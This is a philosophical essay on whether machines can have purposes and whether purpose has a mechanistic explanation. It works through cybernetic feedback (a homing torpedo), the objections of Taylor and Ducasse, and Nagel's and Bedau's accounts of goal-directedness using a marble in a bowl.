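# Whether machines can have purposes, and whether purpose must have a mechanical explanation

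## The question and the words needed to ask it

An action has a purpose when someone does it for the sake of an end, as when people walk for their health or save for a house. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have argued over whether such ends belong only to minds or also to animals, plants and nature at large. The argument spread to machines in the 1940s, after engineers had built devices that steer themselves toward a target. People disagreed over whether a machine can act for the sake of an end or only follows rules, with the ends belonging to whoever built it or uses it. This disagreement rests on an older one about whether human purpose comes from physical parts obeying physical laws or needs a soul, a life force or a will that no mechanism could supply.

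### One act, described twice

A woman at her desk gets thirsty. She walks to the kitchen, goes round a chair in her way, finds the first cupboard empty, takes a glass from the second, fills it and carries it back. The next day a household robot makes the same trip on her instructions, and its visible steps match hers, including going round the chair and trying the second cupboard after getting nothing from the first.

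Several things might be true of the woman and false of the robot. She wanted the water, and she had it in mind before she got up. The water does her good, whereas the robot has no use for it. Nobody sent her, and she could have finished her paragraph first. One can accept some of these proposed differences and reject others, and people who agree that "there is a difference" often mean different ones.

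In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the paper that brought self-steering machines into the debate, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used almost the same act as an example. They observed that someone who decides to carry a glass of water to her mouth selects a purpose, and the movements follow without her commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. They called the purpose of such an act "a physiological fact" rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. But the robot's owner also just names the errand, and the robot moves without her commanding its motors.

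Rosenblueth and Wiener later turned the double description into a challenge, in a 1950 passage quoted at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices. They imagined a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. Most readers will feel that there is an important difference, but it takes some work to say what it is.

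### Three questions

Disputes about the robot often go nowhere because the two sides are answering different questions. At least three are in play:

- Behaviour: can a machine behave as if it had a purpose?
- Ownership: can the purpose be the machine's own, and not just its maker's or user's?
- Explanation: does every purpose, human ones included, have a mechanistic explanation?

The films come close to settling whether the robot behaves as if it were after the water. Anyone who has watched it try the second cupboard will find that hard to deny. The requirements for behaving "as if" are less clear than they look, but they concern patterns in what a thing does, which observers can check for.

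Whether the purpose is the robot's own is a separate question. The robot could pass every behavioural test for purpose and still be serving someone else's, just as a letter can express its writer's regret without feeling any.

The question of explanation applies to the woman as much as to the robot, and a "yes" to it does not imply a "yes" to the question of ownership. Purpose might depend on a kind of mechanism that no robot has, such as a living body. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, takes roughly this position. He argues that organisms have purposes of their own and machines do not, and he points out that explaining living things by their mechanisms does not commit anyone to the view that they are machines.

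Confusing the questions produces bad arguments on both sides. One is "It is only executing its program, so the purpose cannot be its own." This uses an explanation of the behaviour to decide whose purpose it is, and if the woman's behaviour has a mechanism too, the same argument would count against her. Another is "It went round the chair, so it wanted the water," which infers from behaviour alone that the purpose is its own.

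### Goals, functions and two kinds of "why"

"Purposeful" means done for the sake of an end. The definition should not settle what meets that description, because that is the question in dispute. Related terms can be defined more precisely.

A goal is the state of affairs that a system's behaviour is directed at. In an example from *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), a swallow's goal in flying south is to reach a warmer climate. A function is what a part or device is for, even if the part or device fails to perform it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is still for detecting smoke. Only behaviour and processes have goals, whereas static things can have functions. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

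The goal of a single behaviour can differ from its function. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright suggested in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can confirm with lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely something such as escape from predators, but he keeps Wright's distinction. The plankton respond to light, but the benefit of their movement may come from something that merely varies with light. A clock also has a function, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that its performance is purposeful, because its movement is not directed towards a specific final condition.

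An electric kettle switches itself off because steam heats a metal strip, which bends and opens the circuit. This is a mechanistic explanation, which explains what the whole does by its parts, their arrangement and the laws they obey, without mentioning ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) similarly describes explaining the behaviour of a whole by the organization and activities of its components. One could also say that the kettle switches off so that it will not boil dry. This is a teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end", and it says what something happens or exists for.

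*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes a 1946 passage in which Bertrand Russell separated the same two senses of "why". One asks what purpose an event served, and the other asks what earlier circumstances caused it. Russell thought experience had shown that only the second question leads to scientific knowledge. His division is a little coarse for this report, because an explanation such as "She got up because she was thirsty" cites an earlier circumstance but does not mention parts.

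An example in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) shows why that matters. Someone asks the designer of a chess computer how it "figured out" that it should move its knight, and the designer replies that it recognized that its opponent could not counterattack without losing a rook. The reply may be true, and it gives the rationale for the move, but it doesn't explain how a machine could recognize anything. Words such as "recognize", "want" and "believe" presuppose the abilities that need explaining. Dennett accepts these words for the time being, provided that someone can eventually replace them with a description of a mechanism that produces those abilities. A mechanistic explanation of purpose must therefore explain the woman's thirst as well.

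### Whose purpose, and what a thought is about

A thing's purpose is extrinsic if a maker or user gave it that purpose. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people want bottles open. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the thing itself, regardless of who made or uses it. Most people would say the woman's purpose in getting a drink is intrinsic. According to Nicholson, a machine serves the interests of its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf, ultimately to maintain its own organization. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner helps the machine perform well, which ultimately benefits its owner.

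The contrast has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Plato regarded living things as the artifacts of a divine craftsman, directed at a good outside them, whereas Aristotle located the goal of an organism's development within the organism. Kant's account of organisms belongs to the same tradition, and *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces the comparison between organisms and artifacts through the twentieth century.

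The literature uses "intrinsic" in two ways. When Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", they meant that reaching a goal is part of the torpedo's own performance. It is not part of a gun's, since anyone can fire a gun at random. Nicholson's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose concerns for whose sake a goal is pursued, which Rosenblueth and colleagues did not address. Their claim only appears to contradict Nicholson, because a torpedo could be intrinsically purposeful in their sense even if all its purposes were extrinsic in Nicholson's.

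The remaining term is intentionality, the property of being about something. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants a mosquito to buzz off, and the desire is about the mosquito and its possible departure. Intentionality is easily confused with "intention" in the ordinary sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two. A memory of last summer has intentionality even if nobody recalled it on purpose.

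Sentences in a book are also about things, even though books have no minds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* sets out the natural reply, which is that sentences get their aboutness from the people who write and read them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and they call aboutness that does not come from elsewhere original intentionality. An electrical pattern in the robot's memory stands for the glass. Its intentionality may be only derived, like that of the word "glass" on a shopping list, or it may be original, like that of the woman's thought. Much of the dispute about ownership depends on which kind it has.

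### Why teleology fell into discredit

The natural explanation of why the woman stood up mentions the drink, which comes minutes later. Taken at face value, this explanation makes a later event the cause of an earlier one, which Rosenblueth and colleagues named as the chief reason for teleology's bad reputation. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, observed that critics equate teleology with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", which he called a kind of superstition.

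The suspicion is about what Aristotle's translators call the final cause, the end for which a thing is done. In his example, health is the final cause of walking. Galileo and Newton later achieved so much with only the efficient cause, the source of change that comes before its effect, that many scientists concluded they needed no other. In the twentieth century the behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to explain conduct by stimulus and response, tried to remove purpose from the vocabulary of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four reasons, given by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, why teleological notions remain controversial in biology: they seem to posit a special life force, to require backward causation, to be incompatible with mechanistic explanation for both those reasons, and to attribute minds to things that have none.

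The worry about time has a good answer. The woman gets out of her chair because of her thirst, her idea of a drink and her belief that there is water in the kitchen, all of which exist before the drink does. Von Glasersfeld works this out for people who jog for their health. They have come to believe that jogging produces health, and they prefer to be healthy. Their present representation of that cause and its effect sets them running, not the future health itself. Mayr gave a similar answer that does not involve minds. As Okasha reports it, a salmon's return to its natal stream follows an evolved program that exists before the journey begins.

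One can check the answer with a case in which the future event never happens. If the water company has shut off the supply, the woman gets up, walks to the kitchen, turns the tap and gets nothing. She never gets a drink, so no drink caused her to stand, yet she still stood up in order to get one. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, makes a similar point about functions. He argues that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and that where no cutting takes place there can be no backward causation. He grants that this leaves hard questions about what directs a present thing at an outcome that may never happen.

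Explaining purpose by a present representation of the goal puts the cause before the effect. But the representation is about a future state, and that aboutness also needs explaining. The account fits some cases badly, too. Nagel counted a tadpole's development into a frog as goal-directed but could find nothing in the tadpole that resembled a desire or a belief. The account also doesn't settle whether purpose must have a mechanical explanation. The cause would still come first if a soul, rather than a brain, pictured the drink and then moved the body. The vitalists, who held that physical properties alone could not explain the goal-directed organization of living things, could also say that their vital forces acted in the present.

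### The central argument

A short argument claims to close off that alternative.

1. People, at least, sometimes behave purposefully.
2. Purposeful behaviour either has a mechanistic explanation or comes from some other source, such as a soul, a life force or a will.
3. This other source is either purposeful itself or not.
4. If it is purposeful, the question returns: what explains the purposefulness of the source?
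5. If it is not purposeful, appealing to it does not explain purpose.
6. Therefore, if purpose has an explanation at all, the explanation is mechanistic.

Step 4 contains the postponement objection, the charge that a non-mechanical source of purpose leaves the source's own purposefulness unexplained. Hume gave the classic version in Part IV of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), which discusses a divine mind as the source of the world's order. His character Philo objects that the ideas in such a mind would also have an order, which would need a cause as much as the world's does. Appealing to the mind would only "shove off for a moment a difficulty" that then returns in full.

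In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), an essay in the same collection as the chess computer, Dennett applies the demand to psychology. He argues that a theory does not explain intelligence if it credits an intelligent creator or puts clever little men in control of the nervous system. An account of purpose must begin from a world without purpose, as Darwin's theory of natural selection does, to avoid assuming what it set out to explain. His conclusion is milder than step 6. He doubts that anyone can imagine a principle that is neither mechanistic nor question-begging, and he recommends materialism because the only theory found so far to meet the demand is materialist.

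Even if every step holds, whether robots have purposes remains an open question, because step 6 concerns only what explains purpose wherever it exists.

Nine cases test different parts of this argument. A target-seeking torpedo and a marble in a bowl bear on step 1, because classifying either one requires deciding what purposeful behaviour is. A network of simple switches bears on the mechanistic half of step 2, which raises the question of whether someone can build any purposeful behaviour that can be described exactly. A divided sea-urchin embryo tests steps 3 to 5, including whether step 5 would count equally against mechanical parts, which are not purposeful either. A man climbing a ladder raises a doubt about the conclusion, since a complete mechanical account of his climb might leave his purpose with nothing to explain. The other four cases concern the ownership of purposes: a checkers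 program, a vending machine set beside a frog, a swimming bacterium, and trained agents and language models, whose goals, if they have any, come from training.

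## A target-seeking torpedo: purpose as the correction of error

A target-seeking torpedo picks up signals from a ship, such as the noise of its propellers, and steers by them. If the ship turns away, the torpedo turns after it. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues chose this weapon as their example of a machine that behaves purposefully, and they meant it literally. They argued that the torpedo's run is purposeful because it steers by correcting its own error, and that much of what people do works the same way.

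The idea came out of gunnery. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow spent part of the war trying to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, had worked on self-regulation in the body. The mechanism that interested all three, negative feedback, was much older. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces it to a water clock in Alexandria in the third century BC. It also describes James Watt's 1788 governor for the steam engine, in which two spinning balls swing outward as the engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply.

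### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues treated whatever they studied as a closed box. An input is any outside event that modifies the object, and an output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. They called the study of the inside functional, and there they found deep differences, since organisms have proteins and slow nerve fibres where machines have metal and fast circuits. Leaving out the inside makes it possible to compare a cat with a torpedo. The two have almost no parts in common, but an observer can record what reaches each of them and what each does next.

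They then divided behaviour in four steps. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its own output, as a running cat does, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as it does for a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise purposeless (or random). Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal keep correcting it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because it ends before signals about the frog's movements could travel from the snake's eye to its muscles. Finally, teleological behaviour may be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.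 Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second step, which classes some machines as purposeful and others as not. Neither a clock nor a gun has a goal built into its working, and engineers design a roulette wheel to favour no outcome. The torpedo counts as intrinsically purposeful because its steering works by responding to the ship. This reliance on the ship later caused trouble for Rosenblueth and colleagues, because the steering has nothing to respond to when there is no ship.

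Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted that this wording was vague, but kept the concept because they thought it unavoidable. They defined the narrower term "teleological" more precisely, as equivalent to control by negative feedback. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, although one of their own examples of purposeful behaviour, a snake striking at a frog, lacks it. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two ways here, since a signal from the frog sets off the strike but no signal corrects it once it has begun.

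### A steering loop in numbers

Suppose the torpedo is heading 40 degrees to the right of a stationary ship. At regular intervals it measures this error and makes a turn that removes a fraction *k* of it. Each turn leaves (1 − *k*) times the previous error, so after *n* turns the error is (1 − *k*)ⁿ times 40 degrees. A negative error means the torpedo is pointing to the left of the ship.

| Fraction removed, *k* | Start | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
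|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| 2.5 | 40 | −60 | 90 | −135 |

With *k* at 0.5, the torpedo turns toward the ship without overshooting. At 1.5, it overshoots by less each time until it is on course. Any value between 0 and 2 works eventually. At exactly 2, the heading swings between 40 degrees right and 40 degrees left indefinitely. At 2.5, each turn is in the right direction but far too large, so the error grows until the torpedo points away from the ship.

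A torpedo with its connections reversed would fail differently, because each turn would add to the error. With *k* at −0.5, the errors would be 60, 90, 135, all on the same side. This is called positive feedback, and it also makes a microphone howl when held too close to its loudspeaker.

If the ship's motion adds 5 degrees of error between corrections, a torpedo with *k* at 0.5 never eliminates its error. The error at each measurement settles at 10 degrees, because each correction removes half of it and the ship's motion adds 5 degrees back. Prediction helps, because a torpedo that could extrapolate the ship's course would aim ahead of the ship, as the cat does with the mouse.

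An error that already exists causes each of the torpedo's turns, so the loop involves no backward causation. Rosenblueth and colleagues also saw no conflict between purpose and determinism. A homing torpedo and a falling stone can be equally deterministic, but only the torpedo's behaviour depends on its error.

The growing swings in the bottom row of the table resemble a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Patients with this damage show no obvious disturbance of movement at rest. But when they try to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings back and forth, more widely as the glass gets nearer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this was much like a machine with undamped feedback, in which nothing restrains the swings. They therefore proposed that a main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful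 movement.

This comparison is Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that human purposes have something in common with the torpedo's, because a known fault in a feedback loop would produce just this symptom. But the loop explains only how the glass gets to the mouth, or fails to, once the patient has set out to drink. The researchers said little about how the patient comes to have that purpose. They remarked that stimulating the motor regions of the brain triggers a movement but not a purpose, and they thought this was why physiology had made so little progress with voluntary action.

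### Taylor's objections and the pursuing car

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definitions. He argued that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a static object is behaving whenever other things move around it. He also objected that "correlation" was not defined, and that in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

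On that reading, it takes very little for something to have a goal. Suppose a torpedo misses, runs out of fuel and sinks. It has reached a final condition in which it stands in a definite spatial relation to the seabed, but nobody thinks the seabed was its goal. The obvious reason is that people build torpedoes to hit ships, which relies on the builders' purposes. Taylor made this kind of complaint more generally, doubting that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

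Feedback answers the seabed case fairly well, because the torpedo corrected its deviations from the ship's direction and made no corrections that kept it on course for the seabed. So the narrower notion, control by error, survives an objection that is serious for the wider one. Taylor did not object to feedback itself, either. Wimsatt (1970) noted in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that the critics mainly attacked the black-box method and the choice of the word "teleological", and that both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition.

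Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of the journal, protesting that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. As Tugby (2024) reports in *The property of goal-directedness*, they pointed out that a weapon might be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. An investigator could find out what such a weapon homes in on without asking what anyone meant it to do. This is a good reply to Taylor's complaint, since a goal that conflicts with the designer's purposes cannot simply be those purposes read into the machine. But it doesn't show that the weapon has anything at stake in reaching the goal.

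The car that pursues a man comes from the same reply. If the analysis stops at inputs and outputs, it makes no difference whether a driver or a device is in control, provided that the two cars would respond alike to everything, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the driver is after a particular enemy, and a bystander shouts that the man in the road is the enemy's twin brother. The driver brakes. The device keeps going unless its builders gave it a way to take in such news and connected that to the brakes. The driver's belief about who is in the road therefore affects behaviour, though an observer might have to watch for a long time to see it. Engineers could add the missing parts to the device, but those parts would have to keep track of who the man is, which is more than correcting a heading.

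The reply also changed the classification. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener now counted some passive behaviour as purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This looks like a mistake. The roulette wheel had been their first example of a machine without a purpose, and now adding a small weight gave it one. If a needle that settles towards north is behaving purposefully, it is hard to deny that other things that merely settle, such as a marble in a bowl, are too.

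### Belief and desire

Rosenblueth and Wiener had rebuked Taylor for never saying what he meant by purpose. He accepted the rebuke, and in a rejoinder printed directly after their reply he defined purposeful behaviour by the agent's beliefs and desires. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

Neither position was new. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), had provisionally defined purpose by a state of the agent's mind, as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects. Taylor pointed out that the same paper reviewed a thesis virtually identical to Rosenblueth and Wiener's, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Taylor's own definition followed Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), who required three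 things of a purposive act X:

1. The performer believes in some law, for example that if X occurs, Y occurs.
2. The performer desires that Y occur.
3. That belief and that desire jointly cause the performer to do X.

A prospector who digs for gold meets all three conditions. According to Ducasse, a squirrel that stores nuts does not. He assumed that nobody would credit it with a belief about starving next winter or a present desire to avoid starving. His verdict concerns the distant goal of avoiding starvation, so the squirrel might still have the nearer goal of burying the nut.

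Ducasse also discussed a water tank with a ball float, which works much like the torpedo's steering. When someone draws off water, the float drops and opens the intake pipe, and the water returns to its earlier level. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses the same mechanism, in a flush toilet, as its first example of feedback control. Ducasse called the process automatic and denied that it was purposive. In his view, the restored level is an effect like any other, and people call it an "end" only because they take an interest in it.

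A simple torpedo also fails his test. The engineer who connected the underwater microphones to the rudder relied on the law that putting the rudder to the left brings the nose to the left. But the torpedo contains no record of that law, so nothing in it could count as its belief in the law.

The definition does not exclude machines as such, though. Ducasse held that it makes no essential difference whether one describes belief and desire in terms of consciousness or of neurons and nerve currents. If they are special kinds of neural mechanism, an act is purposive when such mechanisms produce it, and the teleological explanation of the act is still correct. "Mechanism and teleology are therefore not logically incompatible," he concluded. His view conflicts with the 1943 paper over which mechanisms amount to purpose, and he left open what the right ones are like inside.

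Taylor and Ducasse may have the order of explanation wrong, since belief and desire need explaining as much as purpose does. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett expected a theory of belief and desire to be part of a broader theory of goals. Belief and desire would then apply strongly to people and apes and less strongly to monkeys, while simpler animals would have only weaker analogues. If Bennett is right, an account of goals has to come first, and defining goals by beliefs and desires would be circular.

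### A target that is not there

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Their searches were clearly purposeful, even though no signal from Vulcan guided them.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this difficulty in 1959. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that if an object is to attain a goal, signals from the goal must at some time direct its behaviour. But people and animals look for things that are not there, and a thing that does not exist sends no signals. So either these searches have no purpose, or something other than signals from the goal makes them purposeful. The 1943 definition of a goal has the same problem, because it requires a relation to another object, and in these searches there is no such object.

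The torpedo that overshoots by more each time is a milder case. It never reaches the ship, but it receives the ship's signals throughout. An observer can work out what the torpedo is seeking by comparing these signals with its turns, because every turn begins in the ship's direction. In an empty sea, there are no such signals to compare the turns with.

Tugby discusses another of Scheffler's examples, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. The crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse, so the behaviour alone does not determine which goal the cat has. An obvious repair is to consider what the cat would do. It would chase a mouse if one came out, whether or not one ever does.

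The repair faces counterexamples. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go for that too, although it is not crouching there to get cream. Or suppose the cat's owner would hold out some salmon the moment a mouse emerged, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Then the cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is now waiting for one. Adding "provided that no obstacle gets in the way" would not help, because nobody could list all the possible obstacles. And if an obstacle is anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes the trivial one that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

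Tugby does not claim to have shown that every repair must fail, but he thinks the prospects are poor. He explores the alternative that directedness at a goal is a real property of certain systems, and that what they would do follows from this property. This would explain why the cat would chase the mouse. It would also leave goal-directedness unreduced, whereas the 1943 paper set out to define it by observable behaviour.

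### Whether a set point can stand in for the target

A more mechanical solution is to put a stand-in for the goal inside the machine. A car's cruise control compares the speedometer reading with a signal for the desired speed, its set point, and adjusts the engine according to the difference. On a steep enough hill the car may never reach that speed, but the device still works towards it. The speedometer measures only the present speed, and the goal is present only as the set point, so no signal comes from the goal itself. On this view, "signals from the goal" was just a loose description of what a feedback loop needs.

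The reply works for cruise control but not yet for the torpedo. The torpedo's set point is a heading error of zero, and a heading error is the angle between its nose and the direction of a ship. Without a ship, there is no angle to measure and nothing to correct. To make the torpedo search, engineers would have to add a routine for circling and listening. They would also have to store a pattern of a ship's sound, so that the torpedo ignores whales and stops circling when it detects propellers. Unlike an angle of zero, the stored pattern stands in for a ship. Le Verrier's calculations of Vulcan's orbit stood in for Vulcan in the same way when astronomers searched for it.

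A stored pattern explains how a torpedo can seek a target that isn't there, but appealing to one concedes a good deal to Taylor. Suppose two torpedoes are circling along the same track in the same empty water, one with a stored pattern for warships and the other with one for ferries. Their inputs and outputs have so far been identical, yet they are searching for different things. An observer who considers only their behavior has to appeal to what each would do if a ship came by, which raises the same difficulties as with the cat. Examining their internal mechanisms would settle the matter, but the 1943 method deliberately excluded them.

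The torpedo's inner workings also resemble Ducasse's definition. Suppose the engineers add a model of how the rudder changes the torpedo's course. One inner state now specifies what the torpedo is to find, another contains information about what its movements will bring about, and the two together produce the turn. Desire and belief have these roles in Ducasse's three conditions, and he had already allowed that mechanisms might fill them. Taylor was therefore right that correcting an error is not enough for every kind of purpose, since a search for something absent needs states that play at least part of the role of belief and desire. Rosenblueth and colleagues could still say that all these additions are purely mechanical.

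All this assumes that the stored pattern is about ships and not just about a certain noise, which is the problem posed by the frog and the vending machine. Tugby has a different worry about the reply, that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have literal inner representations. Nothing suggests, for example, that the amoeba has a picture of the source it follows. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires an inner representation can either accept this and deny that the amoeba has goals, or stretch the word "representation" to cover even the float setting that determines where the water stops in a toilet tank.

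## A marble in a bowl: why steady return to a state is not enough

After 1943, several philosophers wanted a definition of goals that did not depend on a particular mechanism such as negative feedback. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 looked for a pattern of behaviour shared by hunting animals, working kidneys and homing missiles. They settled on plasticity and persistence, but a marble in a bowl, which has no goal, also has both.

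### Plasticity and persistence

A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. In an example from Tugby, a falcon reaches its prey from different places in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves. An observer can test for both features by moving the falcon or the prey, without knowing anything about the falcon's brain. The definitions also avoid words such as "goal" and "aim", so they seem able to explain goals without presupposing them.

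Nagel's model case was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau (1992) retells it in simplified form in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change enough to restore that proportion.

Nagel also stated the idea formally, as Tugby reconstructs it. Let G be the goal state, here blood that is 90 per cent water, and let a set of variables describe the system's parts. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards G if, for some range of primary variations, the other variables change in ways that keep it in G or return it to G. Some systems can compensate for a wider range than others, so Nagel accepted that directive organization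 comes in degrees.

### What the marble does

A marble released on the side of a smooth bowl rolls down, overshoots and eventually comes to rest at the bottom. It gets there from any point on the side, so its behavior is plastic, and it comes back after a flick, so its behavior is also persistent. A damped pendulum, which gradually loses energy, also returns to rest after a gust of wind. Hardly anyone would say that the marble or the pendulum has a goal.

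In a bowl of thick syrup, a marble released 40 millimetres from the centre might be 20 millimetres away after one second, 10 after two and 5 after three. The torpedo's heading error shrinks in the same proportions when each correction removes half of it. In a thinner liquid, the marble might overshoot to 20 millimetres on the far side and then swing back to 10 on the near side, like the torpedo that corrects too strongly but still settles on course.

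Bedau calls the task of excluding cases like the marble the equilibrium problem. Excluding everything that returns to a steady state would not solve it, because that would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, which should count as goal-directed. Nagel was unwilling to call the marble goal-directed because the label would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and no longer distinguish anything.

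### Adding complexity

One might exclude the marble as too simple. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, required the variables to be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. In the bowl, the marble's position determines the force that pulls it back, so the two are not independent. But Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent of which, so Bedau tries the possibilities in turn.

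We could first require that at least two independent variables govern the system, which excludes the marble and the simple pendulum but still admits systems without goals. If a pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, gravity and temperature both govern its swing. If it hangs from a balloon, the pull of gravity on it varies slightly with the balloon's altitude, which depends on atmospheric pressure. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums also meet the condition, as does a marble in a bowl floating on a pond.

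Having two independent restoring forces is not enough to give a system a goal. It does distinguish the blood, which kidneys and muscles both help to restore, from both of these pendulums, where gravity alone pulls the weight back. But a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet beneath it also has two such forces, and it is no more goal-directed than the others.

Gravity and the magnet don't work together, so we might require the restoring forces to be coordinated. This would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude Nagel's model case, the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water and neither responds directly to the other.

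Another proposal is that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. In a pendulum they are not, because the two balance. But they also balance in any goal-directed system that is working properly, because persistence consists of this balance. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised Nagel's account on this point, and Nagel replied by setting aside any balance that the system's own structure produces. In his example, the spread of a Watt governor's arms depends on the engine's speed while the governor is connected to the engine. Once someone disconnects it, any speed is compatible with any spread, because no law of nature ties the two together.

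Bedau answers by imagining that the bowl is shattered. A flick would then send the marble away and nothing would bring it back, so its return depended on the structure of the system as well as on laws of nature. The sides of the bowl play the same role as the governor's connection to the engine.

The last proposal, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal link between disturbance and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau replies by describing an absurd machine in which a steel weight hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet, and this whole pendulum hangs from the weight of a second pendulum. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, which determines the length of the rubber band. The weight still has no goal, even though the causal links are very indirect.

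None of these proposals uses the 1943 paper's requirement that an object supply the energy for its own behaviour. The marble fails this requirement, because whoever pushed it up the side supplied the energy for its return. But a candle flame meets it by burning its own wax, and the flame soon straightens after a draught bends it.

Bedau's counterexamples defeat the conditions he considers, but they rely repeatedly on the judgement that adding one more part cannot give a goal to a pendulum that lacks one. That judgement is questionable, because engineers build torpedoes one part at a time, and it would be hard to name the part that gives a torpedo its goal. So the examples leave open whether some arrangement of parts would be enough for a goal, though Bedau says he has a general argument against this in another paper, *Naturalism and Teleology*.

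### Whether a goal must do some good

Bedau himself thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom need not do anyone any good. He tests this by imagining cases where the return is useful. Suppose an animal has an organ of balance made of a marble-like body in a bowl-like hollow, and the animal keeps its balance as long as the body stays at the bottom. Or suppose people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to test how stable the surface is. The marble moves as before, but now its movement is for something. Bedau denies that the complexity of the surrounding system explains the change. A solar system with many planets, rings and moons could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

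The test supports a conclusion about functions better than one about goals. The marble in the organ gains a function, but the goal of staying balanced belongs to the animal. Bedau claims only that the marble becomes part of a goal-directed system.

He also says that something is good for a plant, for example, only if the plant has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it, and the thing promotes those interests or is part of them. Water promotes them, even though the plant presumably has no attitude towards water. A flow of water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it is not good for the whirlpool, which cannot be better or worse off. The same reasoning excludes the candle flame.

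Bedau regards value as necessary for a goal but not sufficient. On his view, the behaviour need not actually be of value, because it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. This explains how a torpedo that misses can still have a goal. It works less well for the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined, which homes in on innocent people contrary to its designer's intentions. If hitting them benefits nobody and nobody thought it would, then on Bedau's view the weapon does not have the goal of hitting them, even though it steers towards them.

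If Bedau is right, a complete list of a system's forces and variables is not enough to determine whether it has a goal. A mechanistic explanation of goals would also have to explain what makes something good for a plant or an animal. Bedau does not rule out such an explanation. He says his view is compatible with many theories of value, including the theory that people project value onto nature, in which case they might also project goals onto it.

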